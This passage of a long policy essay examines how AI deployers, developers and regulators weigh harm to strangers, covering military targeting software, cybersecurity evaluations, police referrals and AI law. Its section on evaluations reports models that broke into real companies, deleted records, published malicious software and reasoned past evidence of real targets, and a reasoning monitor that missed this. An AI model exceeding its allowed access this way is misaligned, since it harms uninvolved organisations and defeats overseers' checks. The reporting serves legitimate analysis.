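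News reports differ on the legal charge. The Associated Press and Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) quote a finding of "indiscriminate attacks", while EconoTimes quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack". Which charge fits depends partly on what the attackers knew. Aiming at a building does not show that they knew it was a school, and Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that investigators accused US forces of recklessness. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's legal reasoning, and Rona's *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026) says the mission could have argued its case more convincingly. The mission's report is not legally binding. The White House dismissed its findings, and the State Department said it gave them no credibility.

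Accounts of AI's role differ less than some headlines suggest. In Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blames AI, but the article also lists old intelligence and staff cuts. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. Bloomberg did not report otherwise. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

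These statements can all be true, and if they are, nobody was responsible for catching stale data. Palantir left the data to the military, while some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to detect that the data were stale. Maven also falls outside a possible treaty on autonomous weapons because there is a person at the end of the process. According to Bot Mutiny, the definition governments were using in UN talks in November covers only systems that both select and strike a target.

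Families in Minab have had little influence over any of this. Members of Congress have more, but they have struggled too. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported their demand in July, and in October Representative Jason Crow asked when the findings would be published. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections.

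According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, point out inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether civilians are using a building. Staff also draw on more public information and must refresh old targets before a strike. Maven still can't correct the official databases, so an analyst's discovery could be lost again unless somebody updates the record.

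### The case that AI spares civilians

Supporters of AI targeting point out that people make terrible mistakes without it. In August 2021 American personnel watched a car in Kabul for hours, mistook its driver for a bomber, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver worked for an aid organisation. Software does not get tired, and it can compare far more sources than an analyst can. The Minab strike supports this argument as well as the opposite one. Satellite images and one analyst's notes contained evidence that the building was a school, and a system that connected those sources with the target list might have stopped the strike.

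The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made a different argument, that machines can more safely hold their fire. A frightened soldier may shoot at an uncertain threat to survive, but a drone does not need to, because its owner loses only equipment if the threat is real. In the cost rule this lowers M, which raises the threshold even if the army cares no more about civilians. The argument applies best to a drone facing a possible gunman, and less well to a planned strike on a building, where no soldier is in immediate danger.

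Palantir says that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Shabibi found no evidence that it had reduced harm or made strikes more accurate in Somalia, but that doesn't show that it failed to. Because of the looser rules, no one can blame Maven for the extra deaths or rule out that it saved lives, since deaths per strike might have risen further without it.

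Reducing civilian deaths per strike could still leave more civilians dead if it made strikes easier to carry out. The number of strikes in Somalia rose by a factor of 2.4. If Maven had halved the deaths per strike, total deaths would still have risen by about 20%. Whether that would be a good result depends on what the extra strikes achieved, which deaths per strike doesn't measure.

The checks added after Minab are the most promising use, since they look for civilians instead of targets. They also have a threshold, but as with Uber's test car, false positives burden the deployer, while a missed school can kill foreign children. An army that undercounts their deaths will set the warnings to appear too rarely, or let busy staff dismiss them. Civilian-harm specialists had the job of arguing against this, but Central Command had only one left before the war.

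## AI developers: harm to strangers from tests, reports and restrictions

Companies that build AI models also make decisions whose errors harm strangers. They test whether a new model can break into computers, choose when to tell the police about a user, and withhold models they consider too dangerous for general use. False alarms may harm strangers in one of these decisions, and misses may harm them in another, so moving every threshold in the same direction would not protect them.

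### Practice targets that were real

Developers measure a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which it must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its Claude models and found that Claude had broken into three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

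In Anthropic's cases, the models made a false positive when they treated a real company's computers as part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded one company's user data in bulk and deleted records, a detail missing from the July report. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before compromising one company. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems.

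A miss in these tests occurs when the model leaves a practice target alone. The model then looks less capable than it is, and its developer might release it with weak safeguards, which could harm the public. Realistic tests therefore protect strangers as well as endanger them. But unlike a break-in at a company, which can't be undone, a failed exercise can be repeated.

Suppose a break-in costs a real company $500,000, and overlooking a practice target costs the developer $5,000 for another run. Under the cost rule, the model should attack only if it is more than 99% certain that the target belongs to the exercise. If the developer counted only 1% of the company's loss, the threshold would fall to 50%.

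Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate makes the models look more careful than they were, because many of the other runs may never have reached the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests. In 9 of 43 runs, about a fifth, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the earlier tests, the lack of internet access probably protected most strangers more than the models' judgement did.

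### How the models handled doubt

In July Anthropic described the break-ins as mainly an operational failure, because the models had been told that everything around them was simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and attributed the incidents partly to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

The best evidence came from an experiment in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 at points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its behavior unless the proof was unambiguous, in which case it stopped.

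Here, p in the cost rule is the probability that a target is simulated. Each sign of a real system lowers p, so a model that gave the victims much weight would have stopped early. Mythos 5 continued until it had almost no doubt that the target was real, as if its threshold for p were close to zero. Opus 4.7 responded more to evidence. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

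These experiments show more about how much strangers count than a threshold alone would, because the researchers changed the evidence and kept the task the same. They don't establish what the models believed. Anthropic conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote in its reasoning, and its examination of the models' internals gave only weak support for other interpretations.

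In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they could behave better on real systems.

### How long the victims waited

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, found the three incidents the next day, and began notifying the victims on 27 July. It had reached all but one of them when it published its report on 30 July.

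That was quick, but the earliest of these incidents dated from April. The January incident went unnoticed until at least August because the first search had missed a set of test records. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the affected organisations had detected the intrusions themselves. So for months they had no reason to change their passwords or warn the people whose data Claude had taken. Anthropic acknowledged that live monitoring of the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Anthropic would have paid for that monitoring, but the risk of going without it fell on other organisations.

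Anthropic's second search was far more thorough. Software scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the software flagged. Only seven of the flagged runs, fewer than one in a million, belonged to the four incidents, and Anthropic found no others of similar severity. Such low precision would be intolerable in a police search, but here a needless flag used some computing time and harmed no bystander, so Anthropic could set a very low threshold for flagging.

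Anthropic tested new software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

### A false tip about a murder

In October Anthropic disclosed milder cases in which Claude had acted on real websites during tests and internal use. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to make up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. On 18 July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police.

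The police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic contacted them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after Claude sent it. The police said in a statement that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators". A single false tip in the spam folder does little damage. If models sent them often, the police would have to filter tips more strictly and might miss a real one, so mistakes in a software test would harm a witness or a victim's family.

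Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the cases as having had "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic is judging cases it caused, although it also notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House. An outside assessment of the four break-ins may carry more weight, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has an agreement to examine the test records and interview staff.

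Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). The UK institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests either. Developers now bear more of the burden, since sealed tests are less realistic and take work to build. The public could still be harmed if a model has an ability that only tests on the open internet would have revealed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes wider measures at Anthropic and OpenAI, including pauses in some training and slower releases, but adds that "neither is stopping".

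### The account OpenAI did not report

OpenAI's best-known error of this kind was a false negative. Over several days in June 2025, a user in Canada described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. The company's software flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed it, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The managers decided not to contact the police, and OpenAI banned the account.

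On 10 February 2026 the same person, by then 18, carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A news report stored in the AI Incident Database gives the toll as eight killed and at least 25 injured. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

OpenAI's rule was to refer a user to the police only if there was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". A missed threat harmed people in Tumbler Ridge, most of whom had no connection with the company. A false alarm would have harmed a customer, perhaps a teenager visited by police after writing a violent story. OpenAI warned that frequent referrals could cause "distress" to a young person, as quoted in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, a law firm critical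 of the company.

False alarms also hurt OpenAI, because users who fear a police visit may stop using ChatGPT. The cost rule is therefore reversed, as it was for Uber's test car, and OpenAI has a selfish reason to set its threshold too high. It also had a better reason for a high threshold, because a customer whom the police wrongly suspect is just as innocent as a stranger. A single threshold for every country would ignore how much worse the harm can be in some countries than in Canada. A referral that leads to an awkward conversation in Vancouver might lead to prison under a government that punishes what people write.

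### How many innocent users to refer

Screening ChatGPT's users for attackers is as hard as screening government staff for spies, because both are so rare. Suppose 50 of 500 million users are planning a killing, and software and reviewers together refer 40 of them to the police, along with one in every 100,000 harmless users. The police would receive 5,040 names, 5,000 of them belonging to harmless users.

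This might still be worthwhile. If officers could stop one attack for every ten correct referrals, they would prevent four attacks and make 1,250 needless visits for each one prevented. Many people would accept that to prevent a school shooting, provided the visits were brief and polite. They might not accept it if some visits ended in violence, or if the fear of being reported kept troubled users from describing their thoughts to anyone. So the shooting alone can't prove that OpenAI's threshold was too high. That would require knowing how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anybody.

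The word "imminent" was a clearer flaw. It refers to when an attack will happen, whereas the cost rule depends on how likely the attack is and how much harm it would do. The shooting came about eight months after the ban. Even if the reviewers had been certain of an attack the following February, they could have concluded that it was not imminent and not told the police. Waiting may be reasonable for a company that can keep monitoring a user, but OpenAI had just lost its main source of further evidence by closing the account. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public.

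Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described a looser referral rule in a letter to Canadian ministers (O'Leary, 2026). Reviewers could now refer someone who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts would help with hard cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 under this rule. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and periodic checks on the thresholds of its automated systems.

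O'Leary said the work on the new criteria took place "several months ago", which suggests at least some of it came before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have applied the looser criteria to accounts it had already banned for violence, and might have referred this account in time. That would have taken some staff time and produced more false alarms, but only among people reviewers had already found worrying.

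The Canadian government had summoned OpenAI's executives to explain themselves, and its AI minister said he was disappointed. This gave foreign outsiders a say in OpenAI's rule for referring users to the police, though only after eight people had died. Few ministers will summon a company over an hour's police questioning of a harmless user, so the pressure now favours more referrals, much as fines push banks to file more reports. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argued for openness instead. If OpenAI published how many users it refers and how many of those the police find harmless, outsiders could judge whether it had overcorrected.

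### Keeping a model from people who would not misuse it

Developers can also prevent harm by refusing access to a model, but a false alarm then shuts out someone who would have done nothing wrong. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because of its ability to find security flaws. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software.

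If Anthropic had let in an attacker, the victims would mostly have been strangers, although Anthropic would have shared the blame. When it shuts out a harmless organisation, it loses a sale, and the organisation loses a chance to find its own flaws before a criminal does. Anthropic therefore bears part of the harm from both errors. Its share of the harm from a false alarm depends on what the customer would have paid. It would lose much less revenue by refusing a hospital in a poor country than by refusing a large American bank. The hospital resembles the remittance firms whose accounts brought banks little profit, but a successful attack could close its wards.

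The hospital also gains from the restriction, because attackers cannot use the model either. When a selected organisation repairs widely used software, everyone who installs the update is safer, but these repairs do not help with programs that only one hospital or ministry uses. Epoch AI, a research group, judged in June that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, and that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If the seven-month estimate is right, organisations without access had perhaps that long before others could build something as dangerous. They also lost less from the restriction if the model was little better than older ones at finding flaws.

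Some foreigners still had access, since the British institute tested the later Mythos 5. In June, however, the US government ordered Anthropic on national security grounds to cut off access to Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released to the public with added safeguards. iAfrica's *US government orders Anthropic to shut off access to Claude Fable 5* reports that the export-control order was nominally aimed at foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to disable both models for all users worldwide. Anthropic complied but said the government was wrong.

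Nationality is a very poor predictor of misuse. If one foreign user in 100,000 would do serious damage, an order excluding all foreign users would shut out 99,999 harmless people for each dangerous one. It could be justified only if that one person would do more harm than all the others would lose. The government had little reason to count foreigners' losses, but the order affected everyone, so American businesses lost access too. The ban did not last, and by October Anthropic was again describing Fable 5 as a general release model.

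Blocking individual requests does less harm than blocking people. Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so a researcher with an innocent question about computer security would get a worse answer but could still use the rest of the service.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Large developers also publish rules for the worst harms their models might cause. These rules usually set capability thresholds, which describe abilities a model must not have unless certain safeguards are in place. One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered abilities that could lead to "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic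 damage.

A developer is rarely certain whether a model has crossed such a line. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted stricter safeguards without having established that the model needed them. It set a low threshold for this precaution, and a false alarm would have done little harm, since Anthropic paid for the tighter security and expected users to lose answers only on a very narrow set of topics.

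Capability thresholds leave out the likelihood of harm, which developers often describe in words rather than numbers. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) summarises the company's view of one risk from its models as "low, but not negligible". A reader could take that to mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million. If the harm were 10,000 deaths, the first would mean 100 expected deaths and the second 0.01.

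Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that developers also state how much risk is too much, based on both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Multiplying the two gives expected harm, which puts different dangers on one scale. A 5% chance of a cyberattack that kills 200 people and a 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 both come to ten expected deaths. A developer could then compare the harm a safeguard prevents with the harm it causes, and outsiders could compare AI with other dangerous industries. Aviation regulators, for example, expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

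Nobody has comparable records for disasters that have never happened, so estimates for AI could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Koessler and colleagues accept this and recommend using risk limits to set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds for decisions, because developers can test a model's abilities more reliably than they can predict deaths. Some people also object to simple multiplication on moral grounds. They think one disaster with 100,000 deaths is worse than 100,000 separate deaths, since it could destroy a whole society, and they would want a stricter limit on it.

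In principle, expected deaths give every victim the same weight, and so did OpenAI's definition, which referred to thousands of people without mentioning nationality. The financial part of the definition gives less weight to people in poorer countries. A country that produces $10 billion a year would have to lose a decade's output to reach $100 billion, while a much milder disruption in the United States could exceed that. A disaster in the poorer country might still meet the definition because of the deaths it caused, but not because of lost incomes and closed businesses.

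A minimum size also excludes most of the harm in this section. The eight deaths in Tumbler Ridge are far below "thousands", and even a thousand such shootings would each fall below it if a developer assessed them one at a time. A limit on total expected harm would include them. For most outsiders, the minimum size matters more than nationality because they are more likely to be harmed by an ordinary error than by a catastrophe.

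The definitions legislators have since written into law raise similar questions, but developers can change their own limits without asking anyone. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. The people such a model might kill, at home or abroad, had no say in that clause. These limits also don't cover the harm done by withholding a model. If criminals break into a foreign hospital through a flaw that a restricted model would have found, the patients' deaths are attributed to the criminals, and no developer has to count them as harm caused by its restrictions.

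## Regulators: whether harm abroad is counted

AI developers can loosen the limits they set for themselves, so outsiders may be better protected by rules that a government enforces. A regulator can make a deployer count harm it would otherwise ignore, as Pigou's tax does. But the regulator answers to a national government, and it first has to decide whose harm to count. If it counts only harm at home, its rules can correct the deployer's threshold to account for harm to residents while still leaving out all harm to foreigners.

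### An American rule that changed twice

US agencies generally have to estimate the costs and benefits of a major regulation before they issue it. The president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells them how in Circular A-4. Under the 2003 version, agencies should focus on a rule's benefits and costs to "citizens and residents of the United States" and report effects abroad separately. The main total therefore includes effects on a Somali migrant in Minneapolis but not on his mother in Mogadishu, who depends on the money he sends.

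The Biden administration widened the scope in November 2023. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), agencies using the revised circular were to consider all relevant effects of a regulation, which in some cases could include effects on noncitizens living abroad. An agency that counted effects worldwide was also supposed to give a separate figure for Americans if it could.

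Most of the revision's examples of when to count harm to foreigners were about effects on Americans, and none relied on the foreigners' suffering alone. Harm abroad might be a useful proxy for harm to US citizens or interests that was hard to measure directly, or counting it might encourage other countries to regulate too. A legal obligation might also require counting it.

The new version lasted little more than a year. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and bring back the 2003 text (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, Federal Register, 2025). Another order that month made it policy for agencies that evaluate global effects to report them separately from domestic ones, according to a Federal Register notice (2025).

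The 2003 circular gives agencies more discretion over counting harm abroad than it seems to. While it was in force, the Obama administration used worldwide damage to value carbon emissions, and the first Trump administration cited it as grounds for counting only American damage. If officials put the separate figure for foreigners in an appendix and decide by the main total, the counted share for foreigners is zero, even though the agency has measured the harm.

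The circular applies to major rules on any subject, so it could also affect how regulators judge the software that banks use to stop suspicious payments. Suppose wrongly blocking a transfer does $100 of harm, $20 of it to the sender in Minneapolis and $80 to the family abroad, and letting a criminal transfer through does $900 of harm, all of it to Americans. If harm to everyone counts, banks should block a transfer when the probability that it is criminal exceeds 100/(100 + 900), or 10%. If only harm to Americans counts, that threshold falls to 20/(20 + 900), or about 2%. A regulator that counted only Americans could therefore approve thresholds that block far too many honest payments.

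### The social cost of carbon

That example uses invented numbers, but in climate policy officials have published the same estimate with and without harm to foreigners. The climate case involves no false alarms, since everyone agrees that a power station emits carbon dioxide. Regulators have to decide how much of the resulting harm to count.

The social cost of carbon is the damage, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Analysts project future growth and emissions, add a ton, and use models to estimate the lost crops, illness, flood damage and changes in energy bills caused by the extra warming. Much of the damage comes decades or centuries later, so they discount it, reducing its value by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. A century from now, $100 of damage is worth about $5 today at a discount rate of 3%, and about 12 cents at 7%.

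The first Trump administration counted only domestic harm and also used a higher range of discount rates, so comparing its lowest figure with earlier ones mixes the two effects. They can be separated using figures from GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020) and the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The table gives values for a ton emitted in 2030.

| Estimate | Damage counted | Discount rate | Value per ton |
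|---|---|---|---|
| Obama-era working group | Worldwide | 3% | $60 |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 2019 | US only | 3% | $8 |
| EPA, 2019 | US only | 7% | $1 |
| Working group under Biden | Worldwide | 2.5% | $89 |
| EPA, 2023 | Worldwide | 2.5% | $140 |
| EPA, 2023 | Worldwide | 1.5% | $380 |

The estimates use dollars from different years between 2016 and 2020, but inflation explains little of the variation. The value falls by a factor of about 7.5 between the first two rows, where only the geography changes, and by a factor of about eight between the second and third, where only the discount rate changes. The second ratio is very rough because the values are rounded to whole dollars. Excluding harm abroad and discounting future harm more heavily therefore had effects of similar size, and together they removed about 98% of the value.

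Newer science and methods account for the later increase from $89 to $140, and a lower discount rate accounts for the rise from $140 to $380. Geographic scope played no part, because the last three rows all include harm worldwide.

GAO puts the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $50 worldwide and $7 in the United States, both at a 3% discount rate. An agency that counts only domestic damage therefore has a counted share of 0.14. Suppose a regulation would cut emissions by a million tons at a cost of $20 million. It would prevent $50 million of damage worldwide, but only $7 million of that would be in the United States. The agency would reject the regulation because its cost exceeds the domestic benefit, and people in other countries would bear $43 million of harm that the agency did not count.

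When EPA (2019) replaced the Obama administration's limits on power-plant emissions, it justified the domestic figure by citing the circular's sentence about citizens and residents. EPA's count was narrower than that sentence because it covered only direct damage expected within US borders. It would leave out, for example, an American company's losses when a flood closes its factory in Thailand.

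In May 2025 the administration went further. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025), the acting head of the OMB office that reviews regulations, told agencies to consider only the domestic effects of greenhouse gases unless the law required more, and not to put a dollar value on those effects because the uncertainties were too great. Official figures run from $1 to $380, which suggests the uncertainty is real. But a regulation's costs to industry still appear in dollars, and officials comparing costs with benefits can easily treat a benefit without a dollar value as zero. If they do, the total leaves out climate harm to Americans as well as to people abroad.

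### What Americans would pay to protect foreigners

The simplest argument for a domestic count is that a government gets its mandate from the people who elect it and pay its taxes. The R Street Institute, a Washington research group that favours free markets, made this argument in a comment on a proposal to repeal limits on power-plant emissions. It said an agency must compare domestic costs with domestic benefits to find out whether a rule benefits the American public, and it objected that EPA had used a worldwide value of about $220 a ton. The argument has merit, because the $20 million regulation in the example above would leave Americans $13 million worse off, and an agency that published only the worldwide total would hide that from them.

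But this calculation assumes Americans don't care at all what happens to anybody else. Dana (2009), in *Valuing Foreign Lives and Civilizations in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, tested that assumption with internet surveys. They suggested that US residents put a substantial value on foreign lives and settlements, though Dana described them as only a first step. Dana's follow-up article, *Valuing Foreign Lives and Settlements*, points out that if Americans would lose something when foreigners die, an analysis that sets this loss at zero undercounts the harm to Americans, which is a failure even by the standard of the mandate argument.

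Two law professors, Rowell and Wexler, turned this idea into a general proposal in *Valuing Foreign Lives* (2014), which examined how US officials trade domestic resources against foreign lives in regulation, lawsuits and war. Rowell later explained that they had thought officials might have worked out sensible principles in practice that others could learn from. Instead, according to *Normative Complexities* (2015), a response by a University of Chicago law professor, they found "widely divergent practices" and usually "little or no transparency" about the methods.

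Rowell and Wexler recommend that, by default, the government value a foreign life at what its own people would pay to protect it. US agencies value preventing one American death at roughly $13 million, and the country has about 130 million households. If the average household would pay one cent to prevent a foreign death, the total is $1.3 million, about a tenth of the value for an American death. At ten cents, the two values are about equal. A difference of a few cents therefore changes the result greatly, and people have seldom thought about such small amounts, so the wording of the survey could decide it.

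Their method replaces an unstated value of zero with a number that people can dispute. It is also consistent with the mandate argument, because the government is still serving its own citizens' wishes. But it protects outsiders only as much as the public sympathises with them. Americans might pay a lot to protect Canadians and very little to protect Iranians, especially during a war with Iran, when Iranian civilians would be in the most danger from American decisions. Whether a government may favour its own people in this way is a moral question that can't be settled by surveying its citizens.

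### Reciprocity and missing information

Defenders of worldwide counting also argue that it serves American interests, because other countries may count harm to Americans if the United States counts harm to them. The Congressional Research Service notes that critics doubt that such reciprocity would be complete, but partial reciprocity could be enough. In the earlier example, a cut costs $20 a ton and each ton avoided anywhere saves Americans $7. The measure would pay for itself in the United States if each ton cut there led other countries to cut about 1.9 tons that they would otherwise have emitted. It is difficult to show that the American rule would cause those cuts.

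The reciprocity argument applies poorly to false alarms. It could work between the United States and the EU, since each has companies that screen the other's residents. But Somalia has no banks whose software could freeze the wages of families in Ohio, so the United States gains little from a mutual promise to limit false alarms. Reciprocity therefore leaves out many of the worst-off outsiders, whose governments have nothing to offer in return.

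Worldwide damage from carbon seems easier to estimate than domestic damage, which weakens a third argument for domestic counting, that officials know more about their own country than about others. The Obama-era working group found few estimates of damage for individual countries. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Administration Didn’t Use Best Available Science to Estimate the Costs* reports a criticism by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, that the models EPA used were not designed or calibrated to produce domestic figures. One of the three models had no separate US region, so EPA took a tenth of its worldwide total. Damage abroad also harms Americans through trade and migration, so a domestic figure that ignores these links is too low even as a measure of domestic harm.

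The argument is stronger for AI. A British regulator can ask British police what happened after a wrong face match, but an American agency would struggle to find out how much a delayed transfer harmed a family in Mogadishu. Still, that difficulty is a reason to use a rough estimate with a wide margin rather than zero, which is also an estimate and almost certainly a worse one.

### Whom the EU AI Act protects

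AI laws specify which companies have duties and which harms matter, and either choice can leave out people in other countries. The laws seldom require a full cost-benefit analysis of each system.

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells an AI system in the Union, wherever the company is based, and to foreign providers and deployers if their system's output is used in the Union. An American firm that ranks job applicants for a factory in Poland is covered even if it runs the software in Texas. But the Act covers people harmed by the output as "affected persons" only if they are located in the Union.

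The Act indirectly protects some people outside the Union, because it also covers deployers based in the Union. If a German bank used software to score loan applicants in Kenya, its duties to monitor the system and have a competent person oversee it would seem to apply to the Kenyan applicants too. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have applied to targeting software like that used in Gaza or Iran.

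The Act's definition of systemic risk is narrower. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which the Act defines as having "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from a model's reach or its effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. If a model helped someone start an epidemic that killed 10,000 people in Nigeria but did not affect the Union market, it is doubtful that the definition would cover those deaths.

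*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) makes a different criticism of the definition, that it covers only risks specific to the most advanced models, although less advanced ones can also discriminate or produce false information on a large scale. The paper proposes judging systemic risk by the scale of the damage, whether it harms society collectively, whether it is irreversible, and how it spreads through connected systems. None of these tests depends on a border, so the epidemic in Nigeria would meet them easily. The paper considers the EU's Digital Services Act better than the AI Act at identifying systemic risk, but the Digital Services Act's strictest duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

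National borders may matter less when a rule covers a model than when it covers a threshold. A developer that trains a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons will probably release the same model everywhere, so a rule written for Europeans also protects Nigerians. But a platform can set a different threshold for each territory, as Meta reportedly did for the Palestinian territories. European law could therefore make Meta careful about false alarms in France without changing its threshold in Gaza.

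### Selling abroad what is banned at home

The AI Act prohibits some uses of AI. For example, companies may not build face-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet, or use AI to infer employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. The prohibitions apply to placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. The Act defines "placing on the market" as supplying the system on the Union market, and "putting into service" as supplying it for use in the Union. A European company that builds an emotion-recognition system and sells it only to employers outside Europe therefore seems to break no rule in the Act, unless someone uses the output in Europe.

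In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to address this gap by extending the Act to companies in the Union that supply prohibited systems abroad, but the final law left the extension out. The EU's export controls fill part of the gap by requiring a licence for certain surveillance technology when there is a risk that the buyer will use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. That could stop a sale of covert face-tracking software to a secret police force, but probably not a sale of emotion-recognition software to a call centre.

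The EU decided that the harm these systems do outweighs any benefit when the victims are in Europe, but did not count the same harm when the victims are elsewhere. One defence is that an export ban would impose Europe's judgement on countries that may have weighed the harm differently. This defence works only if the people exposed to the system had some say in their government's choice, which is least likely in the countries that would use it for repression.

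The 2026 amendments did not extend the rules to exports. They mainly delayed the duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, until December 2027, or August 2028 if the system is part of a product such as a medical device. The original prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. For high-risk systems, the difference between residents and foreigners is still mostly theoretical, because a Parisian wrongly flagged by one can't yet rely on the delayed duties either.

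### Catastrophes in California and New York

SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, counts deaths abroad the same as deaths in California, because it sets no limit on where victims live. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

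New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set the minimum harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and amendments in 2026 aligned the definition with California's. The law applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, but that requirement does not specify where the victims must be.

Both laws therefore count a larger share of harm to foreigners than the EU's definition of systemic risk does, at least on paper. But like developers' own definitions of catastrophe, they leave out most ordinary errors. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would fall short of 50 deaths and serious injuries even if every injury was serious, and a million wrongly blocked payments would not qualify. California's definition also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, an exclusion that could cover much of the military's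 use of AI abroad.

Enforcement is also domestic. California's attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that breaks the law, but a family in Lagos can't claim anything under it. The family would have to rely on an official elected by Californians to take up a case with Nigerian victims, or sue privately under other laws, which has its own obstacles.

### The smelter at Trail

International law has a rule for governments that let harm cross a border. Its most famous case began with farmers who had no say in the emissions of a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles north of the US border. In the 1920s the company built taller chimneys and increased output, and the wind carried sulphur dioxide down the Columbia River valley into Washington State, where it damaged crops and trees.

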